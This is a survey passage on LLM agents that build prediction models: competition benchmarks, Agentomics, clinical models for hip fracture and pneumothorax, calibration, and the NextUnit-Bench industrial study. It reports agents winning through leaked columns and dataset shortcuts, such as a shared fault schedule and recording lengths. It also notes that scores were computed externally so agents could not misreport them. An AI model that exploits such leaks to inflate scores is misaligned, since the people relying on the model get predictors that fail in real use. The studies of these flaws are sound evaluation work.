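They also choose the measure of success. In the Riyadh study, taking the length of each appointment into account helped, but an agent told to maximize the AUC would have no reason to do so. Even Pro² Agent, which begins by analysing the problem, looks for obstacles to a higher score and takes the choice of score as given.

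Competitions leave some judgement to the entrant. In the Reddit task, for example, the agent chose to hold out whole rules. But the test data usually come from the same source as the training data, whereas a factory may need a predictor for equipment that nobody has collected data from.

Competitions can even reward a habit that would do harm in practice. One Lite task asks which requests for a free pizza on Reddit succeeded, and one of its columns gives the name of the person who paid, if known. Any request with a name in that column succeeded, so a program can make perfect predictions from it. An agent that uses the column wins a medal, but the column would be empty for a new request. The maintainers list this fault and several like it on *MLE-Bench*, but have postponed the repairs to keep old scores comparable. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four faulty tasks before comparing Malena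 with the other systems.

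## Agents that build biomedical prediction models

Many problems in molecular biology are set up much like Kaggle tasks, with a table of sequences or molecules, a column of measured outcomes and a score that the field has agreed on. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will die has to assemble the table itself, and a high score doesn't show that the model is safe to use. Two studies from 2026 automated the modelling in these settings, one for computational biologists and one for clinicians.

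### How Agentomics works

Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentomics*, describe a system of that name which needs only a table with a column of correct answers. The user can add a description of the data and choose the measure of success. A separate LLM agent then carries out each of seven steps, working from short summaries of the earlier ones:

1. Explore the data.
2. Split them into a training part and a validation part.
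3. Decide how to represent them, for instance how to turn the letters of an RNA strand into numbers.
4. Choose the type of model and its settings.
5. Write a training program and train the model.
6. Write a program that makes predictions for new data.
7. Look for systematic errors in the predictions.

An ordinary program checks the results. It rejects a split if the same sample appears in both parts, and it tests the training and prediction programs on a different subset of the data. If a check fails, the agent receives the error message and tries again. One pass through the steps takes about half an hour and produces a working model. Another LLM call then reviews all the passes so far and writes instructions for the next one. After eight hours, the system delivers the model with the best validation score.

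The agents never see the test data. A program computes the test score once the run is over, and it also computes the validation scores, so the agents cannot misreport them. They can still tune too closely to the validation data. Martinek and colleagues checked for this by comparing the validation and test scores of all the models within each run. The median correlation was 0.96, so models that scored higher in validation usually scored higher in the test too. In the weakest 15 per cent of runs, the median was only 0.59.

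### Which human records it beat

Martinek and colleagues ran the system three times on each of 20 public datasets and compared the results with human researchers' best published scores.

| Field | Datasets | Example of a task | Best of three runs beats the human record | Average of three runs beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | 6 | Predict how mutations change a protein's stability | 6 | 3 |
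| Drug discovery | 9 | Predict whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain | 2 | 0 |
| Gene regulation | 5 | Recognize enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | | 11 | 5 |

The paper's headline result, 11 of 20 tasks, counts only the run that scored best on the test data for each task. A biologist with a new problem cannot choose a run this way, because the correct answers for new data are unknown. Of the 60 individual runs, 19 beat a human record. On a task about how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein to human cells, the three runs scored 0.247, about 0.50 and 0.934, where 1 is perfect. The human record was 0.747.

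The agents did worst in drug discovery, where they never tried graph neural networks. These networks treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and are common among the leading human entries. The agents did better at predicting whether a short RNA strand binds to a target. In the best run, they began with logistic regression and later built a grid showing which letters of the two strands can pair, much as human experts had done. Nobody had given them this idea, though the LLM may have picked it up from published papers. The final model combined five earlier ensembles and scored 0.880, above the human record of 0.860, but the three runs averaged 0.832.

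Agentomics also placed higher than other agents in all three fields. The fairest comparison is in gene regulation, where the agent Biomni used the same LLM. Agentomics beat 60 per cent of the human entries on average, while Biomni beat 31 per cent. For the other two fields, Martinek and colleagues took the other agents' scores from an earlier benchmark, so differences between LLMs may explain part of Agentomics' lead there.

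The LLM cost an average of $9.40 per run, excluding computing costs, and all 60 runs delivered a working model. Three runs on the same problem would cost about $28. The user could keep the model with the best validation score, but that score was least reliable in the weak runs.

The enhancer benchmarks use random stretches of the genome as counterexamples. A biologist who needs to tell enhancers from other active DNA would have to build a different dataset before starting Agentomics.

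### Specialists and a single prompt

Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, used records from one Israeli hospital, Sheba Medical Center, to predict which patients would die within a year of emergency surgery for a broken hip. The data covered 2,604 patients aged 65 or over who had surgery between 2017 and 2023, and 36.9 per cent of them died within a year.

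The specialists compared ten types of model and preferred XGBoost. They then wrote a structured prompt for ChatGPT-o3, an LLM from OpenAI. The prompt gave the LLM a role, described an analysis meant to replicate their own, and specified the results they wanted. They also chose the AutoML tool for the code, TPOT, which searches for a good combination of models. The team ran the code exactly as ChatGPT-o3 wrote it, so the LLM could not revise it as a coding agent would. The code produced three models whose predictions are combined by majority vote.

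| | Specialists' XGBoost | ChatGPT-o3 with TPOT |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.846 | 0.844 |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 72.6% |
| Share of deaths flagged in advance (recall) | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Share of flagged patients who died (precision) | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Share of survivors flagged | 9.6% | 36.4% |
| Deaths missed per 1,000 patients | 153 | 42 |
| Survivors flagged per 1,000 patients | 61 | 230 |

The last two rows follow from the rates above them and the overall death rate. Shuchami and colleagues call the two models comparable, and by AUC they are, since a difference of 0.002 is negligible with only about 520 patients in the test set. But the automated model would flag 557 of every 1,000 patients, while the specialists' model would flag 277.

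Most of this difference comes from the threshold, the predicted risk above which a model flags a patient. With a lower threshold, the XGBoost model would catch more of the deaths but raise more false alarms. As with overbooking and reminder calls, the right setting depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A needless check-up does little harm, but a needless conversation about end-of-life care might do more. Shuchami and colleagues judged models mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall but doesn't account for these consequences. The automated model had the higher F1 score, 0.698 against 0.667.

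The paper reports no faults in the generated code, but it contains numerical errors. The team also trained both models on data in which deaths and survivals were more evenly balanced. The results for the automated model list a false-positive rate of 0.129 and a true-negative rate of 0.833, but these two rates should add up to 1. The model's recall, precision and accuracy imply that it predicted death for roughly a third of the survivors, so both rates are probably wrong.

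Repeating a run may not reveal mistakes in the code. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude the records of 7,802 patients with an eye disease. Human researchers had already analysed these records. According to a summary by the physician Yusuf Yeşil, *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis* (2026), all nine of Claude's analysis plans used the right statistical framework. However, Claude made the same coding errors in separate runs, so agreement between the runs was not evidence that they were correct.

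### The expertise in the prompt

Shuchami and colleagues tested their automated method with a prompt that specialists wrote after solving the problem themselves. The specialists already knew which outcome to predict, how to divide the patients and which measures to request, and they had confirmed the dates of death and checked the meaning of the variables with medical experts. The method automated their programming with ChatGPT-o3 and their search for a model with TPOT. Shuchami and colleagues conclude that it could open predictive modelling to clinicians without technical training, but the experiment did not test whether such clinicians could use it.

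A surgeon working alone could easily overlook when each variable is recorded. The variables include the patient's temperature and blood pressure during the operation and the time spent in the recovery room. A model that uses them can guide care after surgery, but including them in a model meant to inform the decision to operate would be data leakage, because their values aren't known yet.

Shuchami and colleagues acknowledge that experts would still have to define the question, check the data and review the result. To test whether untrained clinicians can manage with less help, researchers would need to have them write their own requests, perhaps with one of the tools designed to guide them.

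*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at University Hospital Aachen in which a clinician describes the goal in ordinary language and checks the agent's interpretation. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, then makes up to 30 changes to the code, one at a time, and keeps those that improve the validation score.

One of the tasks was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, so a model can score well by recognizing drains instead of collapsed lungs. This shortcut is useless for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Adding a clinician's knowledge of the problem to the request cut the share of false alarms that fell on images with a drain from 40 to 19 per cent. The share would have been 16 per cent if drains had played no role. The model also became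 better at ranking images without drains in every group of patients the team tested.

The agent also wrote a user guide that contains a reasoning error. The default threshold catches only about 60 per cent of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 84 per cent of the other images. The agent justified this setting on the grounds that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to catch more cases and accept more false alarms. A clinician could notice this error without reading any code. Six clinicians who tried the system found that it interpreted their goals correctly, but all wanted extensive external testing before anyone used such models on patients.

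### Whether a 20 per cent risk means 20 per cent

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates. Among patients with a predicted 20 per cent risk of death, about 20 per cent should die. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

Shuchami and colleagues report no calibration results for either model, and one of their techniques probably makes calibration worse. To balance the data, they used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients who resemble those who died. If deaths then make up half of the training data instead of 36.9 per cent, the odds of death rise by a factor of 0.631 / 0.369 = 1.71. A patient whose true risk is 20 per cent has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A model trained on the balanced data would predict odds of about 0.25 × 1.71 = 0.43, or a risk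 of 30 per cent, though it could still rank patients by risk in the same order.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, examined whether agents make this kind of mistake. They gave four agents 15 medical prediction tasks, with 12 hours for each, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE). For most tasks this involves sorting patients into bands by predicted risk and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who had the outcome:

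ECE = sum over all bands of (share of patients in the band) × |average predicted risk − observed share|

Suppose that 100 patients have a predicted risk of 20 per cent and 30 die, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 60 per cent and 55 die. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error (ECE), is 0.075. Models built by Autoresearch, a version of OpenAI's Codex instructed to test one change at a time, also had an average ECE of 0.075. Those built by plain Codex averaged 0.086. Simple models with fixed settings were better calibrated, averaging 0.027, but both agents beat them on the main score in 14 of the 15 tasks.

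Two practices caused most of the difference. In 14 per cent of the experiments, agents submitted ranks as if they were probabilities, so a patient ranked above 90 per cent of the others might receive a "risk" of 90 per cent. This accounted for three-quarters of the difference. Most of the rest came from agents that adjusted the training for rare outcomes, as SMOTE does, but did not convert the results back into realistic risks. The average error after such an adjustment was 0.160 without the conversion and 0.008 with it.

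The agents were doing what the task asked, since neither habit has to lower the AUC. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of a task on hospital readmissions, the average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the AUC stayed about the same. Calibration also depended on the LLM. With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Qwen3.8 Flash, the models Codex built were almost as well calibrated as the simple models. The main scores for the two LLMs were too similar to show this difference.

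### Models at a second hospital

A model's performance may depend partly on the practices of the hospital that supplied its data. Shuchami and colleagues had no patients from other hospitals, but other 2026 studies tested agent-built models at new sites.

Zhou and colleagues ran a particularly well-controlled test of whether models that predict deaths in intensive care work at new hospitals. They compared models trained on data that included other patients from the test hospitals with models trained only on different hospitals, using the same 11,133 stays to evaluate both. Codex's AUC was barely lower without training data from the test hospitals (0.875 versus 0.877).

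Models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, transferred much less well. When Codex could train only on patients from one hospital, its score at a second hospital was 52 per cent of its score when the training and test patients came from both. Adding 500 patients from the second hospital to the training data raised this to 67 per cent. The simple models' scores fell about as much, which suggests that the task itself is hard to transfer. The drop may also be partly because sepsis is harder to predict in the second hospital's patients.

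In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (2026), Feng, Kothari and colleagues describe how a team found and reduced a gap between two sites. A clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists directed an agent that reads emergency-room notes. Its task was to find five yes-or-no questions that predict whether a child with a head injury has a brain injury. The team worked in four rounds:

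1. The first model had an AUC of 0.92. One of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually know only after a scan. Many of these children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis. After the team removed such cases, the same model scored 0.88.
2. The second model scored 0.90, but it treated a normal result on a test of consciousness as a sign of higher risk.
3. The team required each answer to change the risk in a medically plausible direction. The AUC remained 0.90, but it was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and only 0.71 at Mission Bay in San Francisco.
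4. Oakland had supplied three times as many patients, and loss of consciousness was a much better predictor there. The team gave both campuses equal weight in training, after which the AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay.

Despite its overall score of 0.90, the model had a serious weakness at one site. The final 0.86 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team had seen the test results for both campuses before changing the training. Testing the model at a third hospital would give a fairer estimate. The team also started with equal numbers of children with and without a brain injury. This balance helps a model learn which signs matter, but without a correction its predicted risks would be far too high in an ordinary emergency room.

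A simpler kind of model is easier for a new hospital to inspect. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, had an LLM propose rules for short checklists, while an ordinary program tested the rules on patient data and selected the best. Their checklist for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis gives one point for each of four findings:

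- Lung function has fallen by at least 15 per cent from its best level in five years.
- It is at or below 50 per cent of the expected value.
- It is at or below 30 per cent of the expected value.
- The patient has needed long courses of intravenous antibiotics.

Two points mean high risk, so anyone whose lung function is at or below 30 per cent is classed as high risk on that measure alone. A doctor can see this by reading the list and decide whether it makes sense for local patients. On two tasks with external data, such checklists ranked patients better than established guideline scores.

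### Patients who are missing, and decisions that may not change

The hip-fracture data include only patients who had surgery and whose clinical records were complete, so people too frail for an operation are missing. If staff tend to skip a blood test for certain patients, those patients are missing too. The model's test scores don't measure how well it would perform for the patients left out.

An overall score can hide differences between groups of patients, even when those groups are in the data. In the four tasks on deaths in intensive care, Zhou and colleagues found that every agent-built model ranked the oldest third of patients least accurately. The simple models had the same weakness. Across all tasks, agents checked their results by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments. A hospital can request this check if someone there thinks to ask for it.

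None of these studies measured whether doctors would treat patients differently if they saw the predictions. Age and a low level of albumin, a blood protein, were among the strongest predictors in the hip-fracture models, and doctors already know that both are warning signs. Even a sound predictor may change little, as in Zurich. A hospital would therefore want a trial in which some surgical teams see the predicted risk and others do not, in addition to meeting the legal duties that come with medical use. If the outcome were death within a year, the result would not be available until at least a year after the last patient joined.

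## Agents that build failure predictors for industrial machines

A factory wants to replace a bearing shortly before it fails. Its engineers can train a failure predictor on vibration readings from bearings that have already worn out, but the predictor has to work on one that is still running. It is therefore always used on a machine it did not learn from, whereas for the hospital models a second site was an extra test.

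Prognostics and health management (PHM) is the engineering field that covers diagnosing faults, tracking wear and estimating how long a machine will last. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen and colleagues tested agents on PHM tasks with a benchmark called NextUnit-Bench. Each agent has two hours to turn labelled data from some machines into a program, which then runs on machines the agent has never seen.

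### The tasks and the score

The benchmark uses 24 public datasets.

| Task | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a machine's condition | 8 | Which fault, if any, a gearbox has |
| Estimate remaining useful life | 7 | How many cycles an aircraft engine has left |
| Measure wear or loss of capacity | 6 | How worn a milling cutter is after each cut |
| Detect anomalies or warn of failure | 3 | Whether a hard disk will fail within seven days |

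Chen and colleagues split these datasets into development and hidden machines in 58 ways, called folds. For example, a dataset covering three milling cutters gives three folds if each hides a different cutter. Three datasets have no separate machines, so the researchers hid whole operating conditions instead. In ten datasets, the program receives the readings in order and must predict from those received so far. This prevents the kind of leakage that occurred when a patient's no-show rate included later appointments.

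It makes no sense to average an error in engine cycles with an error in micrometres of wear, so the researchers compare each program with a baseline on the same data. The baseline error B is the average error of two standard models, a random forest and a small neural network, which they did not tune to the task. If E is the error of the agent's program, its score is:

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

If the baseline misjudges an engine's remaining life by 40 cycles and the agent's program misjudges it by 24, E/B is 0.6 and S is 40, so the program removed 40 per cent of the baseline's error. A perfect program scores 100. A program that is off by 60 cycles would get −50, but the formula raises this to 0, the same score as for a program that does not run. Chen and colleagues average the scores over the folds of each dataset and then over the 24 datasets.

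The task descriptions supply a target and a measure of success, but a plant would have to choose its own. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries give a fictional example in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). A company wants to detect generator failures 30 days ahead with few false alarms, and will count the project as a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The score S measures neither downtime nor maintenance costs. On the engine tasks, an estimate of remaining life that is 20 cycles too long counts the same as one that is 20 cycles too short, although only the first could keep an engine in service until it fails.

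### Agents against AutoML

Four of the agents used what Chen and colleagues call frontier models (those too large to run on a plant's own hardware). Two used open models small enough to run on a single workstation.

| Builder | Average score | Runs without a working program | Runs with a predictor worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
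| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| AutoML with added signal features | 18.7 | | |
| Gemma 4 (local) | 16.5 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 (local) | 14.3 | 29.3% | 27.6% |

The ranking of the four frontier agents is fairly reliable. Repeating the full evaluation changed none of their averages by more than 1.2 points, although two runs of the same agent on a single dataset could differ by more than 30 points.

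The AutoML tools were AutoGluon and FLAML. With the same inputs as the baseline, they scored 11.6 and 13.5. Adding a standard set of signal features raised both scores to 18.7. On one well-known bearing dataset, these features raised AutoML's score from 0 to above 90. On four harder datasets, AutoML stayed below 15 even with these features, while Astra scored between 21 and 100. Someone still has to choose which properties of a vibration signal to include in the table that AutoML receives, and the agents did this separately for each machine.

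The comparison slightly understates AutoML's performance because AutoML received shortened recordings and was given a zero on one dataset where the researchers did not run it. Without that dataset, AutoML scores 19.5 and Astra 43.6, so the missing run explains very little of the difference.

Astra might also have memorized the datasets, since it correctly named 22 of the 24 from their documentation alone. Memorization should have given it a larger lead over AutoML on the well-known datasets, but its lead was 23 points on those and 24 on five lesser-known ones.

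### Published methods on new machines

PHM researchers have published many methods for these datasets. Chen and colleagues selected 20 papers on four of the datasets, mostly by citation count. Astra read each paper and implemented its method within the usual two hours. One dataset has three folds, so this produced 30 implementations, of which 6 beat the design Astra had developed on its own.

| Dataset | Implementations that beat Astra's design | Best method's score | Astra's design |
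|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS (simulated aircraft engines) | 0 of 5 | 23.4 | 44.7 |
| N-CMAPSS (a newer engine simulation) | 2 of 5 | 48.3 | 38.1 |
| Paderborn (bearings) | 1 of 15 | 43.1 | 60.4 |
| Tennessee Eastman (simulated chemical plant) | 3 of 5 | 47.5 | 30.1 |

An engineer who picked the right paper would therefore have done better than the agent on two of the four datasets. But the right paper is hard to identify in advance, and the five methods' scores on the chemical plant dataset ranged from 0 to 47.5.

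The accuracy figures in the papers don't help much with this choice, because they depend on how each paper tests its method. Papers on the C-MAPSS engines usually treat a test engine with more than 125 cycles left as if it had exactly 125. If an engine has 200 cycles left and the model predicts 120, the error is 80 cycles, but under this convention it is 5. Astra implemented four methods this way, and three of them came close to their published errors, at 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When Astra built the same four to predict the true remaining life, they were off by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. The scores imply an error of about 22 cycles for Astra's own design.

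On the Paderborn bearings, three methods with published accuracies of 99.7 to 99.9 per cent reached only 58 to 67 per cent when tested on bearings left out of training entirely. Chen and colleagues believe the original papers describe this kind of test, but they could not obtain the data splits to check.

Astra may also have implemented some methods badly. When given four hours and the papers' own rules, it reproduced the published results in 8 of 14 attempts. Another LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, rated all 30 implementations as faithful, but such ratings are weak evidence. *From paper to benchmark* (Theiler, Comito and colleagues, 2026) tested several agent systems on re-creating 16 PHM papers. LLM judges rated the code of two systems highly, although one produced working code for only three papers and the other for none.

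Such papers are difficult to re-create because they often leave out decisions that change the result, such as how to cut a recording into pieces. Theiler and colleagues cite an audit in which fewer than 1 per cent of PHM papers had released both code and data. They also compared the re-created methods with standard models, and an LSTM (an older type of neural network for sequences) ranked higher than them on average. Chen and colleagues found a similar result, and in both cases the problem could be the methods themselves or the agents' versions of them.

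### Exchanging plans between agents

Astra's lead over Luna could come from better programming or from better decisions about what to build. Chen and colleagues separated the two by having each agent build the other's design:

1. Astra and Luna each build a predictor for every fold.
2. A separate session of Astra reads the finished code and the commands from the run, and writes a plan of about 500 words at most. The plan lists the features, the type of model and the settings that the agent chose by trial. It contains no code and none of the numbers that the model learned from the data.
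3. The other agent receives the plan together with the usual task and data. It has to follow the plan except where this conflicts with the task, and it does not know whose plan it is.
4. It writes and trains its own program, which then runs on the hidden machines.

One of Astra's plans describes a program that estimates the wear of a milling cutter. The program uses only the vibration sensors and the middle 60 per cent of each recording. It measures how strongly the cutter vibrates, sums this over all cuts so far and adds a term for the running-in period. Five simple regression models turn these values into estimates of wear, and the program takes their weighted average. The final estimate can never fall, because a cutter does not get sharper with use. Luna wrote its own code from this plan and got exactly the same score as Astra.

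The table gives the average scores over all 24 datasets. The first row differs slightly from the earlier results because the agents ran in a different scaffold.

| Plan | Luna builds it | Astra builds it |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent's own design) | 31.0 | 44.2 |
| Astra's, based on the data | 36.8 | |
| Luna's, based on the data | | 31.5 |
| Astra's, written without the data | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna's, written without the data | 26.0 | 28.0 |

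Astra's plans raised Luna's score by 5.8 points, which closed 44 per cent of the gap between them (52 per cent in a repeat run). Luna also inherited Astra's weaknesses. Its score rose by 12.2 points on the 18 datasets where Astra had done better than Luna, but fell by 13.3 on the 6 where Astra had done worse.

With Luna's plans, Astra's score fell to 31.5, half a point from Luna's. On 16 of the 44 folds where neither agent scored at the top or bottom of the scale, Astra's program made exactly the same predictions as Luna's, although the two programs shared only 1 to 3 per cent of their lines of code.

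Part of this fall is due to the instructions, which required Astra to build Luna's design even if it could have found a better one. But Astra's version of that design scored barely higher than Luna's, which suggests that Astra's lead didn't come mainly from programming. Programming ability does matter for harder designs. Given Astra's plans, Luna closed only about half of the gap, and Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to its difficulty in carrying them out.

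Those plans were seldom elaborate. Only 6 of Astra's 58 used a neural network, though most combined several models. Astra then simplified all its plans by removing the neural networks, merging combined models into one and replacing specialized software with a standard library. It still scored 42.6 when it built these simpler versions.

### Plans written without the data

Next, both agents wrote plans before seeing any measurements. They received the task description, the machine's documentation and a list of the files, fields and sampling rates. Each agent then implemented its own plans and the other's with access to the data.

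Astra lost 14.7 points when it had to follow a plan it had written before seeing the data, and Luna lost 5.0. Astra's plans of this kind scored only about 1.5 points higher than Luna's, compared with 5.8 or 12.7 points higher for plans based on the data. In repeat runs, the gap between the two agents' early plans was 1.4 points when Astra carried them out and 3.8 when Luna did, so Astra may have a modest lead even before it sees the data.

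These plans roughly measure the agents' knowledge of machines in general. That knowledge is valuable, since the resulting programs scored 26 to 30, well above AutoML. But Astra and Luna have about equal amounts of it, so it cannot explain most of the difference between them. Astra does better mainly because it learns more from experimenting on the data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that frontier models may already know as much about the field as most human experts. The experiment does not test this, because no human expert wrote a plan. Astra and Luna also both come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training, so models from different developers might differ more. The agents' knowledge was less useful for unfamiliar equipment. On the 16 best-known datasets, programs built from such advance plans scored 8 to 12 points lower than Astra's own. On the lesser-known ones, they scored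 15 to 23 points lower, even after the researchers excluded three flawed datasets.

### Why expert toolkits did not help

Toolkits that supply general knowledge should make little difference to agents that already have it. Chen and colleagues gave frontier agents seven toolkits, including a guide to predictive maintenance from Amazon Web Services, NASA's software for predicting failures and a large library of signal features. Over 15 combinations of agent and toolkit, the average change was −0.7 points. The only clear effect was a loss of 4.8 points when Astra had the feature library. The agents never used two of the toolkits in a finished model. However, most of these comparisons are too imprecise to reliably detect a gain of a few points.

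Expert-written help has worked well in other settings. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents packages of instructions and scripts that people had written for particular types of task. The average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent on 87 tasks, and from 23.9 to 39.6 per cent on 14 tasks about industrial and physical systems. The gain was smaller in software engineering, where models have seen many examples in training.

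The two results are compatible. Building a predictor is largely programming and statistics, which the models do well. The packages in *SkillsBench* were also closely matched to their tasks, while the PHM toolkits had to serve many kinds of machine. When agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their own packages first, their success rates fell by 8 to 12 percentage points, so human expertise added something those agents could not supply themselves.

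An LLM can also fail to make use of a good tool. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven LLMs to diagnose faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The LLMs made each diagnosis themselves instead of building a predictor.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 64.7% |
| LLM that sees a specialist model's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist model alone | 83.3% |

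In 295 cases, the LLM had been wrong on its own and the specialist model was right. The LLM failed to adopt the correct answer in 140 of them. A plant with such a model would have done better to use it directly. This supports having an agent build a predictor and then leaving the LLM out of the daily diagnosis.

### When the best agent does worse than the baseline

In 5 of its 58 runs (8.6 per cent), Astra delivered a predictor worse than the simple baseline. The average score does not reflect how bad these predictors were, because S cannot fall below 0. When Chen and colleagues let scores go down to −100, Astra's average dropped from 43.0 to 33.8, while Kimi K3's dropped only from 39.7 to 37.7 and was now higher than Astra's. Both agents had the same share of runs worse than the baseline, so Astra's predictors in those runs were probably much worse than Kimi K3's.

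A plant that needs one predictor gets the result of one run rather than an average. The evaluator gave Astra no warning during these runs, since it reported only whether the program worked. To notice the problem before relying on the predictor, the plant would have to keep some machines' labelled data from the agent and use it to compare the predictor with a simple model.

### A fault schedule that all machines shared

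Such a test can still miss a serious flaw. One of the datasets covers six air-handling units, which ventilate, heat and cool buildings. The dataset's creators deliberately introduced faults to obtain examples of them, following the same schedule in every unit.

Suppose researchers jammed a valve in all six units every Tuesday from 2 to 4 p.m. A program could then report a fault during those two hours each week and ignore the temperatures. It would be right on both the development units and the hidden ones, because all six followed the same schedule. But it would be useless in an ordinary building, where valves jam at any time.

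Most of the frontier agents found and used the regularity in the real data, and it spread between agents through the plans they exchanged. Chen and colleagues then reran the finished programs after shifting each unit's clock by a random amount. Scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less, and the frontier agents lost nearly all their lead over the local ones on this dataset.

This is a shortcut, like the drains on the chest X-rays, but it is harder to detect because every available unit had the same schedule. A model that relies on drains can be caught by testing it on X-rays of untreated patients. An agent can also pick up the schedule shortcut without seeing the data. Building engineers routinely use the hour and the day of the week because heating and cooling follow office hours, and some plans written without the data included them for that reason. Those plans scored up to 37 on this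 dataset, while plans that left them out scored at most 16.

Excluding clock time from the inputs would therefore remove useful information along with the shortcut. The data alone cannot show which patterns come from the building and which from the experiment, so somebody has to know how the faults got into the data. This is also domain knowledge, but no toolkit contains it because it concerns one particular set of records.

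Two other datasets had similar flaws. In the wind turbine data, the length of a recording helped distinguish anomalies from normal operation. In the oil well data, the position of the first requested prediction helped identify one type of event. Astra used both clues. Without the three flawed datasets, Astra's average falls from 43.0 to 40.4, and the ranking of the four frontier agents stays the same.

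### Plants whose data may not leave

An agent based on a frontier model usually sends whatever it reads from the data files to the company that runs the model. CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure not to share sensitive data with externally hosted AI. It points out that even pressures, temperatures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is doing, and that a model trained on them may retain this information.

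The two local models in the benchmark would avoid this problem, but they scored 14.3 and 16.5, no better than AutoML with added features, which also runs on site. Gemma 4 nearly always delivered a program, though usually a poor one. Qwen3.6 failed in 17 of 58 runs, almost always because it ran out of time.

One possible remedy is to use a good design from outside. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen the plans based on Astra's and Luna's work on the data.

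| Plan for Qwen3.6 | Runs with a working program | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 12.6 |
| Luna's | 53% | 14.7 |
| Astra's | 32% | 9.3 |
| Astra's, simplified | 31% | 9.6 |

The better agent's plans made the result worse, because Qwen finished fewer of them. On the folds where it delivered a program both with and without Astra's plan, the scores differed by only about a point. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula that borrows an idea from reliability engineering, where a part breaks if the stress on it exceeds its strength:

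expected score = Φ((θ − c)/σ) × Q

Here θ is the agent's capability, c is the design's difficulty, σ is the amount of random variation, and Q is the finished design's score. The function Φ converts the difference between θ and c into the probability that the agent finishes the design. That probability is 50 per cent if θ equals c, 84 per cent if θ is one σ higher and 16 per cent if it is one σ lower.

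Suppose that an ambitious design would score 50 and a simple one 30. With the ambitious design, the expected score is 0.84 × 50 = 42 for a strong agent with a margin of one σ, but only 0.16 × 50 = 8 for a local model that falls one σ short. If the simple design requires exactly as much as the local model can manage, its expected score is 0.50 × 30 = 15, so the local model does better with the simple design. These numbers are invented, but Qwen's results with the two agents' plans follow the same pattern. The researchers did not measure θ or c separately, so the formula summarizes their results but does not yet predict new ones.

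In half of the 100 failed runs examined, Qwen was making progress but too slowly, often because a single command used up most of the two-hour limit. In a third, it was stuck in a loop, nearly always because it had not worked out how the evaluator would call its program. Of the runs that timed out, 45 per cent had never submitted anything for a check. An experienced engineer would get a crude version working first, then improve it.

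Extra resources did not reliably raise scores. With four hours instead of two, failures fell from 23 to 12 out of 58, but the average score did not rise. A graphics processor changed little because Qwen hardly used it. A step-by-step guide raised the score by 6.4 points in one run and not at all in the next. Two runs with identical settings differed by 7.5 points, which is more than any of these changes raised the score.

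Brilliantov and colleagues ran Kimi K3, which scored 39.7 on NextUnit-Bench, on local servers for their study of competition agents. A company with similar hardware could do the same and keep its data in-house. Plants that can neither send their data out nor pay for such servers have the worst options.

Their position may improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag could be longer in real use. For open models of any size, Epoch AI put the average lag in 2026 at four months. Training for the specific job may also help. MLExpert started from a Qwen3.6 model of the same size, and such training nearly doubled its medal rate on the easier competition tasks. Nobody has reported MLExpert's score on NextUnit-Bench.

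### From a general model to a general modeler

Researchers in prognostics and health management (PHM) have long tried to build models that work on many machines, partly because engineers had no time to design one for each. Chen and colleagues argue that agents remove this reason and move generality "from the model to the modeler". If an agent can build a suitable model for every machine at low cost, no single model has to be general.

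Their results with general models support this. They used one fixed procedure to adapt two time-series foundation models, pretrained on measurements from many sources, to each fold. The models scored 12.5 and 11.2, far below every frontier agent. More careful tuning might have raised the scores, but Chen and colleagues note that a modeler would again have to do that work. The agents' computers had a library for such models installed, but no agent used it in any run.

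Having an agent build a different model for each type of machine creates testing work that the benchmark does not measure. A company with one general model can test it thoroughly and watch how it performs across all its machines. With separate models, someone has to test each one and may need to know a lot about the records to do so, as the air-handling data show.

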